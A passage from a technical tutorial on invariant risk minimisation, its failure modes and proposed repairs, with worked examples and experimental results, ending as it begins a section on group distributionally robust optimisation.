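ICP is a poor fit for images. It searches over subsets of the input variables, and 20 variables already have about a million subsets. Asking which pixels cause a label also makes little sense. A method that makes the search fast in general is unlikely to exist. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant predictor is NP-hard, even for linear models.

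### What counts as an invariant predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues define the property without mentioning causes. A representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor w ∘ Φ if the same head w is optimal in every environment, which means that

Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) ≤ Rₑ(v ∘ Φ) for every environment e and every alternative head v.

For the squared loss and the cross-entropy loss, the best possible head outputs the average label for each feature value. The definition is therefore equivalent to a condition on averages: for any two environments e and e′,

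Eₑ[Y | Φ(X) = h] = Eₑ′[Y | Φ(X) = h] for every feature value h that occurs in both.

With class labels and cross-entropy, keeping the best classifier the same across environments means that Y is independent of the environment given Φ(X) (Lopez-Paz, 2026, *Against All Likelihood*). Once we know the features, we learn nothing more about the animal from knowing which camera took the picture.

The invariance condition constrains Φ only at feature values that occur in both environments. Suppose every camera prints its serial number in the corner of the picture and Φ retains the number. No feature value then occurs in two environments, so the condition holds trivially, even if Φ also retains the background. The head can use the serial number to apply whatever rule works best for that camera. Ordinary training would find the same predictor, and nothing determines how it behaves on pictures from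 a new camera. Feature alignment would penalise the serial number heavily, because it identifies the environment perfectly.

To rule out trivial solutions such as always answering 0, IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest risk:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimises Rₑ(v ∘ Φ) over all heads v, for every training environment e.

IRM is less cautious than ICP because it chooses the invariant predictor with the lowest risk. In the example above, ICP outputs X₁ alone, whereas IRM would choose 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, which is optimal in both environments and has half the squared error. If the way X₂ arises from Y later changes, that predictor fails. IRM discards a feature only if its relation to the label varied during training. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, describes this variation as crucial to the method's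 success.

### The three-variable regression

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce IRM with the system of equations that also causes problems for feature alignment. It resembles the ICP example, except that the variance of the noise in Y changes along with the variance of X₁. Both variances equal σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

To find the best prediction from both inputs, note that X₂ − X₁ equals the noise in Y plus further noise of variance 1. The best estimate of the noise in Y is therefore σ²/(σ² + 1) times X₂ − X₁, and adding X₁ gives the prediction of Y. The three possible regressions are:

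| Inputs | Prediction | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ | σ²/(σ² + ½) · X₂ | 0.952X₂ | 0.976X₂ |
| Both | (X₁ + σ²X₂)/(σ² + 1) | 0.091X₁ + 0.909X₂ | 0.048X₁ + 0.952X₂ |

Only the regression on the cause keeps the same coefficient. ICP would still reject it, because its error variance doubles from 10 to 20. IRM with the squared loss compares only averages, so a change in noise variance does not matter.

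ERM on the pooled data gives 0.0625X₁ + 0.9375X₂. Its mean squared error is about 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 for the invariant predictor. Whether stability is worth such a large increase in error depends on what may change. If only σ² varies, ERM does worse than the invariant predictor only when σ² is below about 0.88, and its error there is still less than 1. But Arjovsky and colleagues also include environments in which the equation for X₂ is different. If someone fixes X₂ at a million, ERM predicts about 937,500 for Y, while the invariant predictor is unaffected.

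They also tested a larger version with ten causes and ten effects. In some set-ups a hidden variable influenced both the inputs and Y, and in some the learner saw only linear mixtures of the inputs. Each of the three training environments had 1,000 examples. The practical version of IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight set-ups, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP tended to reject true causes along with the effects.

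### From the two-level problem to IRMv1

IRM is an optimisation problem with two levels. Checking whether a candidate Φ satisfies the constraint requires training a head to its optimum in every environment, and repeating this after each change to Φ. IRMv1, which Arjovsky and colleagues derive in several steps, is an approximation that ordinary gradient descent can solve.

**Replace the constraint with a penalty.** The new objective is

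Σₑ [Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ sets the weight of invariance relative to risk.

**Choose a smooth measure.** For a linear head and the squared loss, the optimal head has a formula:

wₑ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY].

The squared distance between w and wₑ is the obvious choice for D, but it can have a minimum that gradient descent cannot find. In the three-variable regression with the features (X₁, cX₂), the head w = (1, 0) predicts X₁ whatever the value of c. The optimal head wₑ also uses X₂, and the weight it needs to do so grows without limit as c approaches 0, so the distance does too. At c = 0 the second feature vanishes and the distance drops to zero. Near 0, the penalty falls as c moves away, so gradient descent moves away from the minimum.

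The remedy is to avoid the matrix inverse. The optimal head satisfies E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so we can measure how badly w violates this equation:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the example, this is σ⁴c², a parabola with its minimum at c = 0. For σ² = 10 the two measures compare as follows:

| c | Distance between heads | Violation of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
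| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Fixing the head.** Training could still lower the new penalty just by rescaling, as it can with the CORAL loss. Halving the features and doubling the head's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the penalty by four. The same freedom means that the head doesn't need to be trained. Φ can incorporate any invertible change to the features, so we can fix w at any non-zero value and look for features on which that head is optimal in every environment.

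For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that Φ can output a single number, the prediction itself, with the head fixed at w = 1.0, without excluding any invariant predictor. A linear predictor with weight vector v is invariant for some linear representation and head exactly when v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment. This product is the rate at which the risk changes when all the predictions are multiplied by a number slightly above 1, so the condition tests whether scaling every prediction slightly up or down would reduce the risk in any environment.

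**Write the penalty as a gradient.** With a scalar head and a loss of ½(f − Y)², the violation E[Φ²] − E[ΦY] equals the derivative of the risk with respect to w at w = 1. The derivative makes sense for other losses too, and for any convex loss it is zero exactly when no other multiplier would do better. This gives IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (∂Rₑ(w · Φ)/∂w at w = 1.0)²] over Φ.

If the model has several outputs, such as one score per class, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply them all by the same number. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) gives each output its own multiplier, which makes the test stricter.

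Each training step uses only a small batch of examples. If g is the gradient computed from a batch, the average of g² is the square of the true gradient plus the variance of g, so using g² overstates the penalty. Multiplying the gradients from two independent batches from the same environment removes this bias, because the average of their product is the square of the true gradient. The sample code shuffles the data, splits it into even-numbered and odd-numbered examples, and multiplies the two gradients. It also multiplies the risk by 0.00001, which is equivalent to setting λ to 100,000.

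For the three-variable regression we can solve the penalty by hand. The gradient for a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is

b² + σ²[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b].

If this is zero for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, then b² and the expression in square brackets must both be zero. So b = 0 and a² = a, which means the only linear predictors with no penalty are X₁ and 0, and X₁ has the lower risk.

### The two bits under IRMv1

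In the two-bit example, the average of X₁Y (digit times label) is 0.5 in both training environments, while the average of X₂Y (colour times label) is 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second. For a predictor that multiplies one bit by a constant c, the gradient E[Φ²] − E[ΦY] is:

| Predictor | First environment | Second environment | Both are zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| cX₁ | c² − 0.5c | c² − 0.5c | c = 0.5 or 0 |
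| cX₂ | c² − 0.8c | c² − 0.6c | c = 0 |

The best multiplier for the colour is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so no single value is best in both. For the digit, the best multiplier is 0.5 in both environments. Feature alignment could not detect this difference between the colour and the digit.

Mixtures of the two bits do not escape the penalty either. Take any predictor that changes sign when both bits do, as the ERM predictor does. It outputs pX₂ when the bits agree and qX₂ when they differ, for some p and q. They agree in 70% of examples in the first environment and 65% in the second, and the gradients are zero when

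0.7p² + 0.3q² = 0.65p + 0.15q, and
0.65p² + 0.35q² = 0.55p + 0.05q.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (p + q)(p − q − 2) = 0. Setting p − q = 2 gives a quadratic with no real solution, so q = −p, and the predictor is p times the digit. Then p must be 0.5 or 0. Kamath and colleagues confirm that IRM selects the predictor with p = 0.5, with either a scalar head or an unrestricted one. Its test risk is 0.375, compared with 0.985 for ERM.

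That result assumes a strictly enforced penalty, and in practice λ has to be large. The ERM predictor's gradient is about −0.042 in the first environment and +0.042 in the second, so its squared gradients sum to only 0.0036. Its total training risk is 0.314 lower than the digit predictor's, so the digit predictor has the lower objective only if λ exceeds about 87. Even then, the predictor that minimises the objective still uses some colour. Near the invariant predictor, which is half the digit, adding a little colour reduces the risk in proportion to the amount added but increases the penalty in proportion to the square of that amount. IRMv1 therefore reaches the invariant predictor only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

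Sampling noise is also a problem when the penalty is this small. For the predictor equal to half the digit, the true gradient is zero, but on batches of 100 examples the square of the estimated gradient averages 0.0019, about the size of the ERM predictor's true penalty in one environment. Multiplying gradients from two separate batches brings the average back to zero, but individual estimates still scatter by about 0.0019.

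### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a neural network with Colored MNIST, the image task behind the two-bit example. The error rates are the same: 0.25 for the digit, and for the colour 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test. Each result is an average over ten runs of a small fully connected network:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
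| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The greyscale model is an oracle because it cannot use colour. IRM comes within about six percentage points of its test accuracy, even though nobody specified colour as the feature to ignore. The ERM network relied on colour, which alone gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% at test. No rule based on digit and colour can beat 85% on fresh data from the training environments, so the remaining 2.4 points of the ERM network's training accuracy presumably come from memorising individual examples.

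IRM did not completely remove the influence of colour. Its accuracy fell by 3.9 points from training to test, whereas a model that ignored colour would do about equally well on both, as the greyscale model does. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for each environment were closer together than with ERM, but separated at extreme outputs. They suspect that there were too few examples at the extremes to estimate the differences. They also acknowledge that class-conditional feature alignment could in principle solve this task equally well.

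Choe and colleagues tested how the result depends on the gap in colour noise between the two training environments, keeping the average noise at 0.2. With no gap, no algorithm could tell which feature was spurious. IRMv1 did better than ERM as soon as there was a gap, and better than chance once the gap reached 0.05. As the gap widened further, its test accuracy approached the 70.6% of their greyscale model.

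A second experiment made the digit less stable by using different rates of label noise in the two environments, with the colour noise fixed at 0.2 and 0.1. Test accuracy was 66.2% with equal label noise rates and 70.4% with rates 0.05 apart, so a small difference did no harm. Accuracy was close to 50% when the rates were 0.1 apart, and it fell towards that of ERM for larger differences. The two-bit formulas may explain this drop. With label noise of 0.2 and 0.3, the best multiplier for the digit is 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other, a difference as large as the colour's. IRMv1 favours whichever feature varies less between the training environments, even if that feature is the background.

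Choe and colleagues also built a text version from sentences labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. They flipped a quarter of the labels and ended each sentence with a full stop or an exclamation mark, in place of the colour cue. When the association between punctuation and label was reversed at test, a bag-of-words model, which averages word vectors and ignores word order, reached 30.4% accuracy with ERM and 61.4% with IRMv1. The same model trained with ERM without the punctuation cue reached 61.5%.

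### The linear guarantee

A predictor that is invariant across two training environments is not necessarily invariant in a third. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the invariance does extend to new environments under certain conditions.

The theorem assumes that Y = Z₁ · γ + ε, where Z₁ stands for the stable features and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. A second set of features, Z₂, can be correlated with both Z₁ and the noise in ways that vary between environments. The learner observes only d inputs X, which are linear mixtures of Z₁ and Z₂, and a linear map can recover Z₁ from X. Unlike the corresponding results for ICP, the theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph over the inputs or particular kinds of intervention.

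Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, so that it retains r independent combinations of the inputs and discards the other d − r. The theorem says that if Φ elicits an invariant predictor across the training environments, and these lie in *linear general position*, the predictor is invariant in all environments. General position has two parts. There must be more than d − r + d/r training environments, and for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

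qₑ = Eₑ[XXᵀ]x − Eₑ[Xε],

one for each environment, must span more than d − r dimensions. Roughly, each environment has to contribute a constraint that the others do not already imply.

Let u be the weights on X that give the stable prediction Z₁ · γ, and let v be the weights of the predictor that training found. If the head is optimal in environment e, then Φ maps qₑ, evaluated at x = v − u, to zero. All the vectors qₑ therefore lie in the space that Φ maps to zero, which has only d − r dimensions. If v differed from u, general position would require these vectors to span more than d − r dimensions, so v must equal u.

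Two random halves of one dataset are not in general position, because they have the same distribution. Splitting the data by another variable can make the environments differ, but may also destroy the stable relation. The spanning condition is otherwise mild, since Arjovsky and colleagues show that, given enough environments, it holds for almost every choice of the environments' covariance matrices.

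The condition on the number of environments is harder to meet. With 10 inputs, the theorem requires at least 20 environments for a representation of rank 1 and 8 for rank 5. With 1,000 inputs and rank 1, it requires 2,000. A higher rank lowers the requirement, but the trainer cannot raise the rank at will, since Φ has to discard the spurious directions. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The three-variable regression has two inputs and an invariant representation of rank 1, so the theorem requires four environments, but the calculation above shows that two are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues call their result pessimistic for this reason.

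The theorem does not cover Arjovsky and colleagues' main experiment, Colored MNIST, which uses a non-linear network. Kamath and colleagues note that it does not cover even the two-bit version, because randomly flipping a sign is not the same as adding independent noise. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each environment's constraint removes one degree of freedom from non-linear models too, so that enough varied environments would leave only the invariant predictor. But they could not find a non-linear counterpart of general position that they could prove holds almost always. In 2022, on a web page about their paper, Bottou still described making the idea work at scale as "a thorny problem", but thought it was too early to give up on it.

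Arjovsky and colleagues also left open whether the scalar head is a strong enough test of invariance. The definition requires the average label to match at every feature value, but IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would lower the risk. A predictor that always outputs 0 passes this check even if the average label is not 0, though its high risk usually rules it out. Kamath and colleagues found non-invariant predictors that neither the risk nor the penalty excludes, using only two bits of input. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a non-linear predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but behaves like ERM on data far from the training data.

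## When invariant risk minimisation fails, and the proposed repairs

IRM requires training environments that vary enough to expose every spurious feature, and invariance across them must carry over to new environments. IRMv1's gradient penalty must also be a good substitute for the original constraint, even on a finite sample. Critics have found simple cases in which each requirement is not met, and most of the proposed repairs address only one requirement.

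### Too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski analyse a model in which a label Y of +1 or −1 generates two sets of normally distributed features. The invariant features have the same relation to Y in every environment e. The spurious features have mean Y·μₑ and variance σₑ², which both depend on e. The learner receives a mixture of the two sets and has unlimited data from each training environment.

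If the mixture and the representation are both linear, the outcome depends on whether the number of environments E exceeds the number of spurious features k. If it does, then except in degenerate cases, every non-trivial invariant predictor ignores the spurious features. If it doesn't, and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies IRM's constraint. This predictor has a lower risk than the best predictor that ignores them, so IRM's solution relies on spurious features.

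A small example shows how this happens. Suppose there are two spurious features, the greenness and the roughness of the ground, each with variance 1. For cows (Y = +1) their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, and for camels the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments. But their sum has mean 3Y and variance 2 in both, so it predicts the label in exactly the same way in both. Add one invariant feature with mean Y and variance 1, and let the two labels be equally common:

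| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if the spurious means change sign |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 6.8% |

IRM selects the last row. A better approximation than IRMv1 would not change this, because the sum satisfies the full definition of invariance. A third environment would help. If both means were 2Y there, the sum would have mean 4Y and would no longer be invariant, and neither would any other combination of the two features.

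The second row illustrates another of their theorems, that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and still outperform the invariant predictor in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues think E will rarely exceed k in practice, since complex data such as images probably have far more spurious features than there are environments available.

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), co-written by some of IRM's authors, reports a similar threshold in experiments. One of its six small linear problems has five spurious features whose means vary between environments. On this problem, IRMv1 had an error rate of 48–49% with three environments, about the same as guessing. With about six environments, it came close to the best possible result.

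### A predictor that only looks invariant

With non-linear representations, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that behaves differently on familiar and unfamiliar data:

1. Draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that group's examples.
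2. For inputs inside a ball, let Φ output only the invariant features.
3. For inputs outside all the balls, let Φ output the spurious features too.
4. Use the head that ERM would choose, which gives weight to both kinds of feature.

In high dimensions, the balls can contain nearly all training examples without being very large. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 units from its mean. If the radius is 14 units, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside the balls. The constructed predictor is identical to the ideal invariant one inside them. The gradient penalty is proportional to the square of the share of examples outside, while any reduction in risk from using the spurious features there is roughly proportional to the share. For a fixed penalty weight and a small enough share, the constructed predictor can therefore have a lower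 objective than the ideal one.

In a new environment whose means are far from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like the ERM predictor. If the spurious features are also strongly enough associated with the opposite label there, its error rate exceeds 97%. Adding training environments prevents this only if they roughly cover the space of possible environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM would then do just as well.

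The trick relies on Φ being able to recognise the training environments, much like a representation that keeps each camera's serial number. Kamath and colleagues point out that this depends on environments that barely overlap. The trick is impossible in the two-bit example because the same four inputs occur in every environment, leaving no unfamiliar region. The theorem also shows only that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find it.

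### The linear head

IRMv1's test, which only rescales the predictions, is weaker than the definition of invariance. The two criteria give the same predictor in the original two-bit example, but Kamath and colleagues found that they can give different predictors when the digit is more reliable. Their training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), so the digit is wrong 10% of the time and the colour 20% or 25%. In the test environment, (0.1, 0.9), the colour is wrong 90% of the time.

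Léon Bottou, one of IRM's authors, sent them a short derivation. Write the predictor as uX₁ + vX₂. Let a be the average of X₁Y, which is 0.8, and b the average of X₂Y, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The gradient is zero when

u² + v² + 2abuv = au + bv.

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2auv = v. One possibility is v = 0, which gives the two invariant predictors, 0.8X₁ and 0. The other is u = 1/(2a), and then

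v² = ½ − 1/(4a²).

For a = 0.5, as in the original example, the right-hand side is negative, so there is no such solution. For a = 0.8 there are two, with v = ±0.33. The predictor 0.625X₁ + 0.33X₂ therefore has zero penalty, even though it uses the colour. Such solutions exist whenever the digit's error rate is below 0.146 (or, by symmetry, above 0.854).

Kamath and colleagues report these losses:

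| Predictor | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.25) | Test (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, unrestricted head | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear head | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The outputs they list for the ERM predictor imply a test loss of 0.30 rather than 0.28, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

The linear version selects the colour-using predictor because two errors cancel. In the first environment, this predictor outputs 0.956 when the digit and colour bits are both +1, against an average label of 0.946. It outputs 0.294 when the digit is +1 and the colour −1, against an average label of 0.385. The first output is too high and the second too low, so no single multiplier reduces the total loss. An unrestricted head could correct each output separately, so full IRM rules the predictor out.

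More environments of the same kind would not help, because this predictor has zero penalty in all of them. It also has the lowest risk of the zero-penalty predictors as long as the colour's average error rate is below about 0.29. Raising the penalty weight λ makes matters worse by increasing the weight on the colour from 0.25 under ERM to 0.33 in the limit of large λ.

The damage is to confidence rather than accuracy. Every predictor in the table except the constant 0 has the same sign as the digit, so each classifies 90% of examples correctly in every environment. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on Colored MNIST with these error rates. Based on the two-bit calculation, IRMv1 should have done worse than ERM, but the two had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did worse relative to ERM when the network had separate branches for digit and colour.

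Even full IRM can select a poor predictor when more than one is invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features take the values −1, 0 and +1, and in every environment the average label given either feature is 0.3 times that feature's value. The first feature is 0 a third of the time in every environment. The second is 0 less often in the training environments, which makes it more informative there, so IRM selects it. In other environments the second feature is almost always 0, so the predictor is hardly better than a constant.

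### IRM games

One repair is to allow non-linear heads. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives each environment its own head and uses the average of the heads for prediction. The algorithm updates the heads in turn, lowering the risk in each head's own environment while the other heads stay fixed. The heads are in equilibrium when changing any one of them alone would not lower the risk in its own environment.

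The equilibria correspond exactly to the invariant predictors. Take two environments with heads w₁ and w₂, and suppose that some other head v has a lower risk in the first environment than the current average of w₁ and w₂. Changing w₁ to 2v − w₂ makes the average equal to v and so lowers the first environment's risk, which means the heads were not in equilibrium. At an equilibrium, the average must therefore be optimal in every environment. The proof requires only that sums and multiples of permitted heads are also permitted.

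In experiments, the main benefit was that results varied less between runs. On Colored MNIST, a version that applies the heads directly to the input reached 59.9% test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over ten runs, while IRMv1 reached 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. On a similar task with pictures of clothing, a version that also learns Φ reached 70.2%, compared with 55.3% for IRMv1, and again varied much less between runs.

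However, updating the heads in turn may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose that in the original two-bit example each head can only multiply the colour by a constant. The best average of the two constants is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. If both constants start at zero, updating the first head changes its constant to 1.6, which makes the average 0.8. Updating the second head then changes its constant to −0.4, which makes the average 0.6. The next values are 2.0 and −0.8, and the constants keep moving apart.

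Ahuja and colleagues observed something similar on the clothing task. The two heads assigned colour weights of opposite sign, and training accuracy swung between about 88% and 75%. The combined model depended heavily on colour when accuracy was high and very little when it was low. They therefore stopped training once accuracy fell below a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. The good test results thus depend partly on the stopping rule, which the equivalence theorem does not cover.

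### The reciprocal formulation

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) keeps the linear test but applies it to a different quantity. For the squared loss, IRMv1's condition is Eₑ[f(X)Y] = Eₑ[f(X)²]. Both sides can change between environments, so the condition can hold in every environment without either side being the same across them. Full IRM keeps the average label for each output constant across environments, while Huh and Baidya's alternative, MRI, keeps the average output for each label constant. Its practical version, MRI-v1, requires Eₑ[f(X)Y] to be the same in every environment.

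In Kamath and colleagues' example, this means 0.8u + 0.6v must equal 0.8u + 0.5v, so v = 0. The best remaining predictor is 0.8X₁, which full IRM also selects. Huh and Baidya prove that for linear models MRI-v1 eliminates all the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments' averages Eₑ[X₂Y] are in general position. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem, theirs does not require normally distributed features.

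They tested it on the original Colored MNIST and on a variant in which the digit is right 90% of the time, while the colour is right 100% and 80% of the time in training and 10% at test:

| Method | Original: test risk | Original: accuracy | Variant: test risk | Variant: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44 | 10% | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1 | 0.69 | 66% | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1 | 0.64 | 65% | 0.29 | 90% |
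| ERM, colour unrelated to label | 0.58 | 74% | 0.24 | 94% |

IRMv1 and MRI-v1 have almost the same accuracy, but IRMv1's risk is much higher on the variant. As in the two-bit case, the colour affects the model's confidence more than its decisions.

MRI adds an assumption, which Huh and Baidya acknowledge, that the distributions of the labels and of the invariant features both stay constant. It is a mild form of class-conditional feature matching and shares its main weakness. In the regression that Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce IRM, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The average of X₁Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI-v1 rules out predicting Y from X₁ alone. The only linear predictors it permits are multiples of X₂ − 2X₁, which is uncorrelated with Y, so the best of them always predicts 0. On two collections of real photographs, one of them from camera traps, neither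 MRI-v1 nor IRMv1 improved significantly on ERM. Huh and Baidya suggest that this is because the environments overlap too little.

### Sampling noise and the penalty weight

The calculations so far assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, even an invariant relation looks slightly different in each environment. To imitate this, Kamath and colleagues took three training environments in which the digit predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and changed the error rates to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. They made similarly small changes to the colour's error rates. Deviations of 0.005 are typical of samples of about 7,500 examples.

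The best multiplier for the digit is now 0.51, 0.49 or 0.498, depending on the environment. No single value is exactly right in all three, so IRM with a linear head returns the constant 0. IRMv1 is more tolerant at moderate values of λ, but as λ increases it jumps abruptly to the same constant. The formulas from the previous section give a rough estimate of where this happens. Predicting half the digit gives a total risk 0.374 below that of the constant and a total squared gradient of 0.000051, so its objective is higher than the constant's once λ exceeds about 7,300. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published for IRMv1 uses the equivalent of 100,000.

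Neural networks collapse in the same way. In Huh and Baidya's experiments, IRMv1 with an ordinary penalty often ended up giving the same output for every input, even when they turned on the penalty only late in training. Its test accuracy on Colored MNIST was 23%. Accuracy rose to 66% with an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a term that accumulates past violations of the constraint and so works with a much smaller λ. This suggests that some of IRMv1's poor results are due to the optimiser.

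Choosing λ is difficult because the data needed to tune it come from the unseen environment. Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues selected IRMv1's settings using results on the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues instead picked the network with the lowest training objective on the original Colored MNIST, its test loss was notably worse than that of a predictor that always outputs 0.

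Overfitting causes the opposite problem by making the penalty too easy to satisfy. If a model fits every training example with near certainty, its loss and gradient are close to zero in every environment, whatever features it uses. Aubin and colleagues designed a cows-and-camels problem to show this. The animal's shape determines the label, but its signal is a hundredth as strong as the background's, so a model needs very large weights to use it. IRMv1's error rates were 42–50%, slightly worse than ERM's 40–47%.

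### Adding to the penalty or learning its weight

The information-bottleneck version of IRM adds γ·Var(Φ), a penalty on the variance of the features, to IRMv1's objective. The penalty discourages the model from using more features than it needs. According to *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024), this version addresses the case where the training environments contain too little invariant information.

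Yoshida and Naganuma compared the information-bottleneck version with other variants by calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is invariant, any overconfidence should be the same in every environment, and the information-bottleneck version varied least. However, this measure can't rule out a useless model, because one that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated everywhere if the classes are balanced. They also say that no variant is generally more accurate than well-tuned ERM on new environments.

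The variance term does not correct the failure with a linear head. In the two-bit problem, any predictor with zero gradient has risk ½ − ½Var(f), so adding γ·Var(f) gives ½ + (γ − ½)Var(f). If γ is below ½, the zero-penalty predictor with the highest variance has the lowest objective, and in Kamath and colleagues' example that predictor uses the colour. If γ is above ½, the constant 0 has the lowest objective, so no value of γ selects the digit.

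Total-variation IRM builds on the resemblance between IRMv1's penalty and total variation, a measure from image processing of how much a function changes over its domain. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, use this resemblance to replace the fixed λ with a learned one. A small neural network computes λ from the parameters of Φ. Training alternates between updating Φ to lower the whole objective and updating the small network to raise the penalty term.

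With known environments, the new method improved on IRMv1 in all five comparisons. Average accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.9% for recognising smiles in celebrity photographs, and from 64.7% to 67.1% for classifying land cover from satellite data. When models trained on houses built up to 1950 predicted the prices of newer ones, the mean squared error fell from 0.46 to 0.35. The comparisons don't include ordinary training (ERM), so they don't show whether the new method beats it.

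The theory's guarantees are also limited. For a given Φ, the second step can only raise λ, because the penalty is never negative, and the proof that a solution exists assumes that all parameters are bounded. The convergence proof uses step lengths with a finite sum, so the parameters must converge, but not necessarily to a solution. Learning λ also does not help with Kamath and colleagues' example, where the predictor that uses colour has zero penalty whatever the value of λ.

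### Where IRM can still beat ordinary training

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that in their setting IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve" on ERM. That conclusion does not extend to overlapping environments, where the same inputs occur in several environments with different label frequencies. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and others that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when environments overlap substantially.

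Overlap can also greatly reduce the number of environments needed. For problems with finitely many inputs and labels, Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor. The result assumes that the head is unrestricted and that the probabilities are analytic functions of whatever distinguishes the environments.

Colored MNIST comes close to these conditions, since the same kinds of digit appear in both colours in each environment. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the original version with random settings, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. In Choe and colleagues' experiments, IRMv1's advantage grew as the difference in colour noise between the training environments increased.

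IRMv1 can be less accurate than ERM when the spurious feature remains useful. In Choe and colleagues' sentiment task, IRMv1 was 31 points more accurate than ERM when the punctuation cue reversed, but less accurate on new sentences from the two training environments (57.7% against 71.2% in one and 62.1% against 81.8% in the other). In a future mixture of these three conditions, with the two training environments equally common, IRMv1 would have the higher average accuracy only if the cue were reversed in more than about 35% of cases.

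## Training for the worst group: group DRO and risk extrapolation

Group DRO minimises the risk of whichever group of training examples has the highest risk, without identifying which features are stable. The reasoning is that a model relying on a spurious feature will do badly wherever that feature is misleading. The trainer defines the groups. A group can be an environment, or a combination of label and suspected spurious feature, such as cows on sand.

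### The objective

Let R_g(f) be the risk of predictor f in group g. Group DRO looks for the f that minimises

max R_g(f), with g ranging over the groups.

An equivalent form uses a weight q_g for each group, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1:

minimise over f the maximum over q of Σ q_g R_g(f).

The maximum over q puts all the weight on the group with the highest risk, so the two forms agree. We can also read the weights as the group proportions in future data, where group g makes up a share q_g. A model with a worst-group risk of 0.3 has a risk of at most 0.3 on any mixture of the groups. The objective gives no protection against data that is not such a mixture.

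### The algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm that trains neural networks on this objective. It starts with a weight of 1/m for each of the m groups and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
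3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example with step size η_θ q_g.

Take the two-bit example, with the four combinations of label and colour as groups and a predictor of the form uX₁ + vX₂. Suppose training starts at u = 0 and v = 0.7, which is the best predictor that uses only the colour. Both step sizes are 0.5, larger than usual, to make the changes visible. Three updates might go as follows:

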